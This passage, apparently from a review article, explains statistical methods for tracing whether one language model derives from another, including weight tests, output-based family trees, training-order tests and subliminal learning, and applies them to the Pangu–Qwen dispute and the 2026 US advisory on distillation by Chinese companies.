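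Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture and publicly documented histories. Of the 210 pairs these models form, 69 were related, and the test found all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 10^−308). One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 by training on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. In comparisons of Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values from the weights were between 0.16 and 0.60. One of the four was the original Llama, which has the same architecture and comes from the same company. Zhu and colleagues also used the test to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, derives from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

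Earlier researchers had rejected the distance between weights as a sign of relatedness because some related pairs were further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues found that the same distance did separate related from unrelated pairs once they compared it with the distances for shuffled copies. They suspect that this comparison puts the raw distances on a common scale, much as calibration does for similarity scores. Comparing the models' next-token predictions was much less reliable. By that measure, CodeLlama, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two unrelated models were.

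The guarantee against false alarms holds as long as the symmetry assumption is true of one of the two models. A developer who knows how their own model was trained can therefore rely on a low p-value without trusting whoever made the other one. A high p-value doesn't rule out copying, because someone who copies a model can shuffle its hidden units before releasing it. The shuffled copy works just as well, but the order test will probably miss it.

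### A test that survives shuffling

For such cases, Zhu and colleagues designed what they call a robust test. Hidden units in many language models have two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up". Each unit computes a weighted sum with each set, passes the gate sum through a simple function, and multiplies the result by the up sum. The test matches the two models' units by their gate activity, then again by their up activity, and checks whether the two matchings agree.

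Suppose a copier shuffles a layer of five units so that the partners of units 1 to 5 are now 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The order test gives −0.3 and detects nothing. But the gate matching and the up matching both give 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, so the correlation between the two matchings is 1. Shuffling cannot hide the relationship because each unit's gate and up weights move together.

The robust test doesn't need the symmetry assumption, but its result is not an exact p-value, so Zhu and colleagues checked it on the 141 unrelated pairs. The results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be, so about 5% of unrelated pairs should fall below 0.05. For the 69 related pairs, the result was again below about 10^−308. The 141 unrelated pairs provide less evidence than 141 independent pairs would, because they all come from the same 21 models.

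In theory, the two matchings could also agree when neither network derives from the other. If two separately trained networks learned the same features, a unit in one could have a true counterpart in the other, and both matchings might find it. Agreement between the matchings, unlike the order of the units, can therefore depend on what the networks learned.

Zhu and colleagues took a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2, replaced one of its layers with a new layer twice as wide, and trained the new layer from random weights to reproduce the old one's outputs. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and their test matched the new layer to Llama 2's original every time. As they argue, this shows that the test is hard to evade. But the new layer inherited no weights, so it must have matched because it learned the same function. If a layer's function can determine its units this closely, two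 layers that learned the same function independently could match too.

Whether whole models converge this far is an empirical question. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture (OLMo, with 7 billion weights) on the same dataset, but with separate random starts and the data in a different order. The robust test gave the following results:

| Training tokens | Result of the robust test |
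|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.027 |

Zhu and colleagues read these results as ordinary variation, and they may be right. If the four results were independent, at least one would be this low about 10% of the time. All four are also far from the values for related models. But the results fall steadily, as they would if the models were gradually converging, and 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of what Llama 2 was trained on. Continuing the two runs would show whether the trend is real.

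The robust test can also compare individual layers. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, or removing parts of it. Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of the larger model had probably been kept, and found that the remaining hidden units came from throughout each layer, not just its beginning. They also found that StripedHyena probably shares its embeddings and some of its attention weights with Mistral-7B, although the two models have different architectures. Two models can therefore be related in some parts and not in others, like proteins that have only a fragment in common.

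### What counts as independent

Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random, so two models can count as independent even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs (distillation). A high p-value is therefore not evidence against either. A low p-value doesn't show which model came first or whether both derive from a third.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, adopt nearly the same definition and borrow the biological term. They call two models homologous if their weights evolved from the same weights, and they contrast this with homogeneity, which is similarity of output. Their method compares the two models' embeddings for the tokens that both vocabularies contain:

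1. Find the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's.
2. Find the reordering of the embedding's n coordinates that comes closest to this rotation, and measure the agreement. The measure, c, is n for perfect agreement.
3. Calculate an approximate upper limit on the p-value, n! × exp(−c²/2). The factor n! allows for the number of reorderings searched.

If the models started from separate random weights, every rotation should be equally likely, and almost no rotations are close to a simple reordering.

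Zhang and Goldstein tested whether shared training data could produce a false match. They trained four models with the same architecture, one for each combination of two sets of starting weights and two datasets. Models matched only when they had the same starting weights, regardless of their data, though some patterns did appear in the attention weights of models that started differently. This is the clearest evidence that the method detects shared starting weights rather than shared data, although the models had only 291 million weights each.

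A match can also return after someone removes the evidence for it. Zhang and Goldstein took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, gave it a different tokenizer, set all its embeddings to zero, and continued training. After 1.6 billion tokens there was no significant match, but after 3.3 billion the p-value was 10^−4,750, and by 12 billion it was 10^−20,806. The rest of the network still had its inherited weights, which apparently forced the new embeddings back into the old arrangement.

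A p-value this small rules out coincidence under the stated assumptions, but other explanations are far more probable than 10^−20,806. For example, someone may have compared the wrong files. Two developers could also have used the same architecture, initialization code and random seed (the number that determines the "random" values), in which case their models would count as homologous although nobody had copied a trained model. This is unlikely between companies with different software, but a match in weights is strictly evidence of a common starting point, from which copying is inferred.

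### Fingerprints from representations

Some methods for tracing a model's origin compare activations instead of weights. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) runs both models on 200 questions, records the activations at the last token in one layer, usually the eighteenth, and computes the CKA between the two sets. A high score is taken as evidence that one model derives from the other.

In the original results, models derived from Llama 2 had an average CKA of 0.96 with it across layers, while unrelated models averaged 0.24. Llemma scored 0.996 even after long additional training. Shuffling the hidden units does not change the score, and pruning up to 90% of a model's weights did not prevent identification.

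Separately trained models can become similar, so a fair test of REEF needs control pairs with the same architecture and training data but different random initializations. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 with OpenLLaMA and Amber, which have the Llama architecture but were trained on different data, and found low similarity. They present this as a strength, because REEF can distinguish models trained on different data. But the difference in data might fully explain the low scores, so the comparison doesn't show what score REEF would give a model trained from scratch on Llama 2's own data.

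Later results suggest the concern is justified. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from several developers, none of them derived from another. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, even with a version of CKA corrected for the bias from wide layers and few inputs. Zhang and colleagues had treated scores below 0.5 as the sign of unrelated models, so by their threshold none of the 21 pairs would count as unrelated. When Tang and colleagues gave the same architectures new random weights, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so architecture accounts for part of the similarity and training adds more.

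They then repeated REEF's procedure on a base version and an instruction-tuned version of each model.

| | Average for related pairs | Average for unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Corrected CKA | 0.801 | 0.646 |

The averages differ, but the two groups overlap. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 against Qwen2.5-7B, which Tang and colleagues class as unrelated. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-7B both come from Alibaba and may well share training data, which would make them the kind of control pair that the original experiments lacked. The average for unrelated pairs, 0.718, is also three times that in the original study, perhaps because newer models have more similar training data than those Zhang and colleagues chose. The different choice of layers and models could also contribute.

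REEF is still useful for narrowing a list of possible source models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a new run on 34 models, where REEF ranked the true source first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. But a ranking always puts some model first, even when the true source is not on the list. *DistDNA* (2026), which describes a method for identifying models from the text they produce, warns of false accusations in this situation. It recommends that any claim with serious consequences also rest on documents or on evidence from the weights.

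REEF's weakness comes from what it compares, not from CKA itself. In *AWM*, Zeng et al. (2026) matched up the weights between models, applied a corrected CKA to them, and separated 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated ones without error. This is a strong result, but with no false positives in 90 pairs, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### The Pangu–Qwen dispute

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. It is a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of having built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means using the weights of an ordinary model to start a mixture-of-experts model and then training the new model further.

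The accusation rested mainly on a simple statistic. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) computed the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices in every layer. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. They then correlated each curve with the corresponding curve in the other model.

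| Attention matrix | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Models known to share an origin had nearly identical curves. These included a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from one of its own smaller models.

Huawei denied the accusation the next day. Its research division, Noah's Ark Lab, said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). Huawei also said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, according to the news site The Decoder.

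The main technical objection is that the statistic reduces millions of weights to one number per matrix, and the general shape of the resulting curve may depend on the architecture and the training method. If the spread rose steadily with depth in two unrelated models, their curves would have a correlation of 1. Correlations usually range from 0.3 to 0.7, so models already share part of this pattern without any copying. Within the Qwen family, they ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to natural variation among models with common methods and infrastructure. A correlation of 0.927 is much less striking against a baseline that reaches 0.9 than against one that reaches 0.7.

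Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that convergent training could make unrelated models with fewer than a billion weights look as if one derived from the other, but they do not raise this concern about larger models. They did not compare any two models with the same architecture and training data but different random starts, so they cannot say how high a correlation convergence alone would produce.

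However, the statistic has done well in later testing. Zhang and Goldstein compared several methods on LeaFBench, a collection of models with known relationships.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of related pairs found when 1% of unrelated pairs are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| Yoon and colleagues' statistic | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Zhang and Goldstein's method | 100% | 100% |

If the accusers' statistic of 0.927 is above the threshold in the last column, its likelihood ratio is about 99, which would turn prior odds of 1 to 10 into a probability of about 91%. But this ratio applies to Pangu only if the benchmark's unrelated pairs are as similar in design and training as Pangu and Qwen would be if Huawei's account is true. If unrelated pairs that similar often reach 0.9, the ratio is much lower.

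The other evidence comes from code and testimony. Writing for the news site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Huawei's published code still contained a copyright notice from the Qwen team. The notice shows that Huawei reused code, which the company did not dispute. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports Huawei's position that it had used open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Two models can run on the same code without sharing any weights. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese news, mentions a former employee's claim that Pangu reused elements of Qwen. Such testimony bears directly on the model's history, but its value depends on what the person was in a position to know.

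Later work has not settled the matter. Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models, including Pangu, which they listed as "of unclear origin". A year after the dispute, *modelDNA* (2026) reports that HonestAGI's online analysis was taken down and that no neutral party had been able to rerun the numbers. It presents a tool meant to make future cases less improvised. The tool compares each suspected pair with a background of unrelated pairs and can return no verdict. When a measurement is missing, the tool fills in the average for unrelated pairs, so missing data never counts as evidence of copying.

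Because Huawei published Pangu's weights, outsiders can apply stronger tests than the one that started the dispute. Pangu has a different tokenizer from Qwen, but Zhang and Goldstein's experiment suggests that outsiders could still detect inherited weights. Comparing the order of units or coordinates would be much more informative than correlating curves, because convergence should leave that order random. Even a clear match would not show that the two models still compute their answers in the same way after so much further training.

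### Known histories and repeated training

Researchers can often check tests of model descent against a record of the models' true history. Biologists mostly lack such a record and usually check their methods against databases such as SCOP, whose judgements about descent are themselves inferences. Zhu and colleagues could compare their results with the developers' documentation of which model came from which, so their classification of 69 pairs as related did not depend on the test.

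Researchers can also repeat a model's actual training with one thing changed, as with the OLMo pair and Zhang and Goldstein's four small models. They could make the control that REEF lacked in the same way. By contrast, nobody can rerun the evolution of trypsin to see how often the same fold appears, and simulated evolution depends on a program's predictions of protein structure.

Both advantages have limits. Repeating the training of a large model is expensive, so the controlled experiments used small models or short runs. The fully trained models available for comparison usually differ in more than their starting weights. Records can also be incomplete. Zhang and Goldstein could not tell from Alibaba's technical report whether Qwen2.5-7B was a continuation of Qwen2-7B or was trained from scratch.

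In a dispute, the accused party usually holds the records. Huawei could support its account by releasing Pangu's initial random weights and copies of the model saved early in training. A model trained from scratch predicts text badly at first and improves gradually, whereas one upcycled from another model starts with most of its source's ability and with weights that closely match the source's. Outsiders could check a short stretch of the run by retraining from one saved copy and comparing the result with the next, using a small fraction of the computation needed to train the whole model.

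## What matching outputs show about copying, distillation and common data

Many companies offer their models only through a website or an API (an interface that lets programs send questions and receive answers), so outsiders can compare the models' answers but cannot examine their weights. Matching answers have at least four possible explanations, and several can apply to the same pair of models.

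| Explanation | Observation that favours it over the others |
|---|---|
| The answer is right | The models agree on questions they get right, but no more than chance predicts on questions they get wrong. |
| Common data | Both models repeat an error from a document older than either of them, and so do other models that learned from it. |
| Distillation | One model repeats errors or phrases that first appeared in the other's answers and that were not available elsewhere. |
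| Inherited weights | One model's outputs carry traces of chance events in the other's training, such as the order of its data. |

Common data and distillation overlap in practice. People post chatbot answers online, so a developer who collects web text may train a model on another model's outputs without querying that model.

### Shared mistakes

Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, whatever their histories, so their mistakes are more informative. The 60% agreement on wrong answers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* came from the Helm leaderboard. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs of models gave the same answer to 42% of the questions both got wrong, against 12.7% for random choice.

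Random choice is too low a baseline, because some wrong options are chosen more often than others. Suppose that the three wrong options on every question attract 75%, 15% and 10% of wrong answers. When both are wrong, two models that choose independently with these probabilities will agree 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² of the time, or 59.5%, which is almost exactly the Helm figure. So 60% agreement is not in itself evidence of a link between two particular models, although the calculation does not rule out common data, since models may favor the same wrong option because they learned from the same text.

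Other models' answers to the same questions provide a better baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looks at the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, and counts how often both give the same wrong answer. The expected rate is the chance that both are wrong on such a question, multiplied by the rate at which other models' wrong answers coincide. If two models are each wrong 40% of the time, independently, both are wrong on 0.16/0.64, or 25%, of these questions. If other models' wrong answers coincide 60% of the time, the expected rate is 15%, and only agreement above that needs further explanation.

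Some models also favour particular positions in a list of options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for this with a shuffled baseline that keeps each model's own distribution of wrong answers. On 46 difficult science questions, it found that confident mistakes were partly shared between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, and all four models tested missed six of the questions. The sample is small, and one comparison, with only 12 joint mistakes, was not statistically significant. The article lists flawed questions, shared training biases and common misconceptions among the possible causes.

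When nearly every model gives the same answer and it is marked wrong, the question may well be flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, on which all 37 models tested were marked wrong. All 37 gave the same answer to one of these questions, and 36 gave the same answer to each of six others. Some of the official answers may be wrong, in which case the models agree because they are right.

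Agreement on mistakes also rises with ability. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5 points. A high rate of agreement between two strong models is therefore weak evidence that they are related.

Independent training is a poor explanation for extremely high agreement on wrong answers. When two Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and one of them was probably built from the other's text-only relative. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed 99.87% of the time, giving different answers on only about four of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, no publicly stated link between the two is known. The agreement rate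 doesn't identify the cause. One company may have used the other's model, or the leaderboard may have stored one model's answers under both names.

### Family trees built from outputs

Biologists reconstruct family trees from the genetic differences between populations. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, applied the same mathematics to 111 open and 45 closed language models. They treated a piece of text to be continued as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene:

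1. Take 128 short openings, for example from solutions to mathematics problems.
2. Have every model continue each opening 32 times, and keep the first four characters, so that differences between tokenizers matter less.
3. Calculate the similarity of each pair of models.
4. Convert the similarities into distances, and use a standard algorithm called neighbour joining to draw a tree.

The similarity is

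S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where P₁(a|g) is how often the first model continues opening g with a, and the sums run over all openings and continuations. The distance is −log S. Suppose there is one opening, which the first model continues with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20%, while the second does so 60% and 40% of the time. Then S is 0.56/√(0.68 × 0.52), or 0.94, and the distance is 0.06.

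Yax and colleagues tested the method on five models descended from Mistral 7B whose developers had disclosed their ancestry, and the algorithm recovered the true tree. Five models can form 105 different trees if every branch splits in two, so this result is unlikely to be luck. With openings taken from computer code, the algorithm again got the branching right but put the root in the wrong place.

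In the larger tree, most families formed clear clusters, but OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were mixed together, even though they come from three different organisations. Yax and colleagues point out that each was trained on its own version of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The tree therefore grouped models by data as well as by descent, and a reader can't tell from the tree alone which of the two explains a grouping.

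*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that common data can even outweigh descent, using an earlier method that counts how often two models produce the same next token. The developers of Pythia-1.4B also trained a separate version of the model on nearly the same text, with duplicate documents removed.

| Compared with Pythia-1.4B | Share of matching tokens |
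|---|---|
| One fine-tuned copy | 0.82 |
| The separately trained twin | 0.80 |
| Another fine-tuned copy | 0.77 |
| Ten models from other families | 0.49 to 0.65 |

The twin scored higher than a true descendant. Testing it against the models from other families would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁵, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that it was a copy. The other families were the wrong baseline because none of them shared as much training data with Pythia-1.4B as the twin did.

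Trees built from model outputs therefore group models by resemblance, which follows descent closely when fine-tuning is the main source of similarity. They are useful for sorting many undocumented models, but placing two models on the same branch does not prove that they are related by descent.

### Why ancestry is a network

A tree is also accurate only if lineages split and never merge or exchange genes. Bacteria do pass genes to other species. The genes for β-lactamases, the enzymes that destroy penicillin, often spread this way, so a bacterium may have inherited most of its genes from one ancestor but acquired its antibiotic resistance from a distant species. Biologists can draw a separate tree for each gene, but they need a network to show the history of the whole organism.

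Models can have even more mixed ancestry. A developer can merge two models by averaging their weights, which gives the result two parents, or distil several unrelated teachers into one student. The student's starting weights may come from yet another model.

A small example shows why no tree can represent such a history. Suppose that model P learns from teachers A and B, Q from B and C, R from C and D, and S from D and A. Let the distance between two models be the number of teachers that only one of them had. Neighbours in this ring, such as P and Q, are 2 apart, while the opposite pairs, P–R and Q–S, are 4 apart. There are three ways to divide the four models into two pairs, and the distances within the pairs add up as follows:

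- P–Q and R–S: 2 + 2 = 4
- Q–R and S–P: 2 + 2 = 4
- P–R and Q–S: 4 + 4 = 8

On any tree, the two largest of these sums must be equal. Here they are 8 and 4, so no tree fits. Neighbour joining would still produce one, for example with P next to Q and R next to S, but that tree would not show that Q and R are just as close, as are S and P.

Biologists can often trace a gene that crosses between species because it brings its own sequence. Distillation passes on behaviour without passing on any weights, so there is much less to trace. Yax and colleagues left merged models to later research.

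### The order of the training data

The order in which a model read its training data is a neutral detail that can show in its outputs. Developers usually shuffle the data, so a document's content doesn't affect when the model reads it. But models remember text they read recently slightly better than text they read earlier. Kuditipudi and colleagues based a test on this difference and named it after the palimpsest, a reused parchment that keeps traces of its erased writing.

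Suppose that Alice has trained a model and suspects that Bob's model derives from it:

1. Alice picks a random sample of n passages from her training data and notes the position tᵢ at which her model read each one.
2. She obtains the probability that Bob's model gives to each passage, μ_B(xᵢ).
3. She obtains the same probability from a reference model, μ₀(xᵢ), that is known to be independent of hers. This corrects for passages that any model would find easy to predict.
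4. She computes the rank correlation

ρ = corr(rank(log μ_B(xᵢ) − log μ₀(xᵢ)), rank(tᵢ))

ρ should be positive if Bob's model derives from Alice's, and close to zero if it is independent of her training run, even if he used exactly the same documents. The p-value comes from a standard formula in which the test statistic is about ρ√n, where n is the number of passages. True correlations are between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give a statistic of 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, while a million give a statistic of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

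Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers published their training data in order. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. The three weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. Further training weakened the trace, but an OLMo model still had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after another 544 billion tokens. Detecting the trace in that model needed 64 million tokens of queries. A separately trained twin of a larger Pythia model had a correlation near zero, so the test did not repeat the token-matching method's error.

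Alice doesn't need the exact probabilities. In one experiment, sampling a single token for each of three million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that testing a commercial model would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini.

They also devised a version of the test for cases where Alice has only some text that Bob has published. She repeats the last part of her training several times with the data reshuffled, and checks whether Bob's text is more probable under her original model than under the retrained ones. With very small models, 320 tokens gave p-values below 0.001. But the test lost its power once Bob had fine-tuned on a number of documents equal to 1% of those in Alice's training run.

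A low p-value shows that Bob's model depends on Alice's training run, but not necessarily that it inherited her weights. One published Pythia model, labelled as trained on the data without duplicates, had a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ when tested against the training order of the version with duplicates. The label is probably wrong, but the test cannot distinguish a copy of another Pythia model from a separate run trained on the same data in the same order. Distillation might also leave a trace, because the text a teacher model generates depends slightly on the order of its training data. The experiments covered only models that had inherited weights through fine-tuning or averaging, so it is still unknown whether the test can detect distillation.

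Few companies publish their training data, let alone its order, and this is the main practical obstacle to the test. A company can run the test privately on a suspected copy, but outsiders would have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student outputs "cat"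 more often than it did before fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small change Δ. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and Δ is

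Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which can never be negative. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore also moves the student towards the teacher's other traits, or at worst has no effect on them. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between the outputs has other causes as well, and the argument fails.

Early experiments found no transfer between different models, and some later ones found none either. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers. The student named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training.

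Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can occur without a common starting point but is usually much weaker. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, and the median rise in those students' probability of naming it.

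| Teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97%, 35.3 points | 86%, 9.6 points |
| Random starting weights only | 47%, 6.0 points | 37%, 2.1 points |
| Data only (its order for Pythia, the collection for OLMo) | 16%, 1.9 points | 48%, 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19%, 0.8 points | 37%, 2.5 points |

Starting from the same trained model helps most. Sharing only the random initial weights made a clear difference in Pythia but not in OLMo.

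An investigator could try to test for descent by giving a suspect model an unusual preference, having it write numbers, and training the suspected source on those numbers. If these shares are treated as rough probabilities, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of about 5 for Pythia (97/19) and 2.3 for OLMo (86/37). A large effect would be more persuasive, but even among unrelated Pythia models the largest rise was 61 points.

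A negative result would be hard to interpret. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, and in other models the effect depended on details of the set-up. A Qwen student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves 50% of the time when the instructions matched those used in training, but only 13% of the time without any instructions, close to its original 9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on called LoRA. But Tang, Anand and Paulo got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

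Subliminal learning is also poor evidence about distillation in general. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that ordinary text can pass biases between unrelated model families. A trait that two models share could therefore have passed through numbers or ordinary sentences, or come from common data. Developers who remove every mention of a trait from a teacher's outputs have no guarantee that the student won't acquire it.

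### Models that give another model's name

The public often begins to suspect distillation when a model's output names another company as its developer. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of confusion in seven of 27 models. In one well-known case, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek denied that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and blamed common training data that included links to OpenAI. When asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro answered that it was a model from the Chinese company Baidu. That answer seems more likely to have come from Chinese web text that mentions Baidu's chatbot than from copying by Google.

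Li, Zhuang and colleagues attribute the confusion to hallucination, because the models' outputs were otherwise quite different from those of the models they named. This difference is good evidence against one model being a renamed copy of another, but much weaker evidence against distillation, since a developer might use another model's answers for only a small part of training.

*Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models, including some from US and French companies, named the wrong developer. If about a quarter of undistilled models and all distilled models did this, a wrong name would have a likelihood ratio of only about 4 in favor of distillation. The true ratio could be higher, because some of the 11 may have learned from the models they named. A correct name is no evidence against distillation, since a developer can easily train a model to give it. iFlytek later corrected Spark's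 answers about who developed it.

### Account records and the September 2026 advisory

The recent accusations against Chinese companies rely mainly on records of who accessed the models, rather than on matching outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and traces of the infrastructure they used, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same activity. It says the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded publicly when it was published. According to the legal-affairs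 site Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also said in February that they had been targets, and Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI extended the accusation to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The companies allegedly got access partly through resellers called "transfer stations" and premium subscriptions shared across teams. The advisory calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

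These accusations combine three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Innocent or competing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The company queried the model | Account, payment and network records | Another customer used the same reseller |
| It trained its own model on the answers | The content and timing of the requests | Staff used the model for programming or for comparisons |
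| The answers account for much of its model's ability | A comparison with a version trained without them | The company's own data and research |

Account records are far better evidence for the first claim than similar outputs, because common data cannot create a payment record. For the second, Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful as training material. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Both details fit distillation better than ordinary use. Some use was ordinary, though, since the advisory says MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development.

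The third claim is the hardest to establish, and account records alone are not enough. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions that developers use in the main stage of training, but they are a lot for fine-tuning, where carefully prepared examples can have a big effect. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) nevertheless concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

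The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and it dates R1 to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. This inconsistency is a reason to want the underlying records, which outsiders cannot inspect, but it does not refute the accusation.

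China rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). She also said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, 2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The agencies and Anthropic agree that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to unauthorised access and the scale of the extraction, which a general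 defence of the technique does not address.

The advisory recommends that US companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. The same method could connect the two kinds of evidence if companies used it to plant neutral details. Suppose a company chose at random between two equally good wordings for each of 20 unusual questions, and gave the chosen wordings only to the suspected accounts. An unconnected model would match 18 or more of the 20 choices only about once in 5,000 attempts. If a suspect's next model matched that many, its outputs would be evidence that the answers had reached its training data, which account records cannot show.
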